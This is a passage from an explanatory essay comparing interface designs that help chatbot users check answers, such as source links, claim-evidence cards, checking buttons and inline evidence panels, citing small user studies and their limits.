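Asking the chatbot to justify its answers is quicker, but it may only make people more confident. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer three questions each, then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling it that it was wrong. Only 3 of the 47 repeated answers changed, while confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Most of the original answers were right, so some of the extra confidence was justified, but people corrected few of their mistakes.

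PaperTrail saves users from searching for the relevant passage, but it took about 90 seconds to process each question they wrote themselves. It answered suggested questions instantly. Participants rated it less usable than the ordinary interface. The true difference may be larger, because the researchers discarded data from 12 people, some of whom had been unable to engage with PaperTrail because of the delays. Faster models would shorten the wait, but users would still have just as many cards to read.

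The table sets these costs beside what each design does for people who don't choose to check.

| Design | Extra work for the reader | Effect on people who don't choose to check |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | Opening and reading a page | Little sign of better or worse choices |
| Claims matched to evidence | Waiting, then reading the cards | Unknown |
| Optional checking button | One click | None |
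| Required checking button | One click per answer | Less belief in false claims |
| Plainer conversational style | None | Less trust in false claims |

The last two designs reach all users, but they put more responsibility on the developer. A required check has to be accurate, since people who have just seen an answer pass it have little reason to look further. The experiment also covered only one short session. Someone who had to press the button twenty times a day might find it tedious and soon click through without reading the result.

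An easier compromise would be to show the evidence inside the answer. Warren and colleagues' interviewees thought sources were essential, but worried about the effort of checking them and whether they were reliable. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people engaged more with evidence in a drop-down panel than with evidence behind an external link. If the panel quoted the sentence that gives a trial's length and number of patients, a non-expert could compare it with the chatbot's claim in a few seconds, but would still need to know that those details matter.

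None of these experiments took place in a product that people already used for their own questions. The researchers supplied the topics, and most participants spent less than an hour on them, so the results can't show whether people would keep checking after the novelty wore off. A company with a popular chatbot could find out by giving a random share of its users a different layout and recording how often they opened the evidence over several months. The company would also need to know which answers were wrong to learn whether the layout improved users' judgement.
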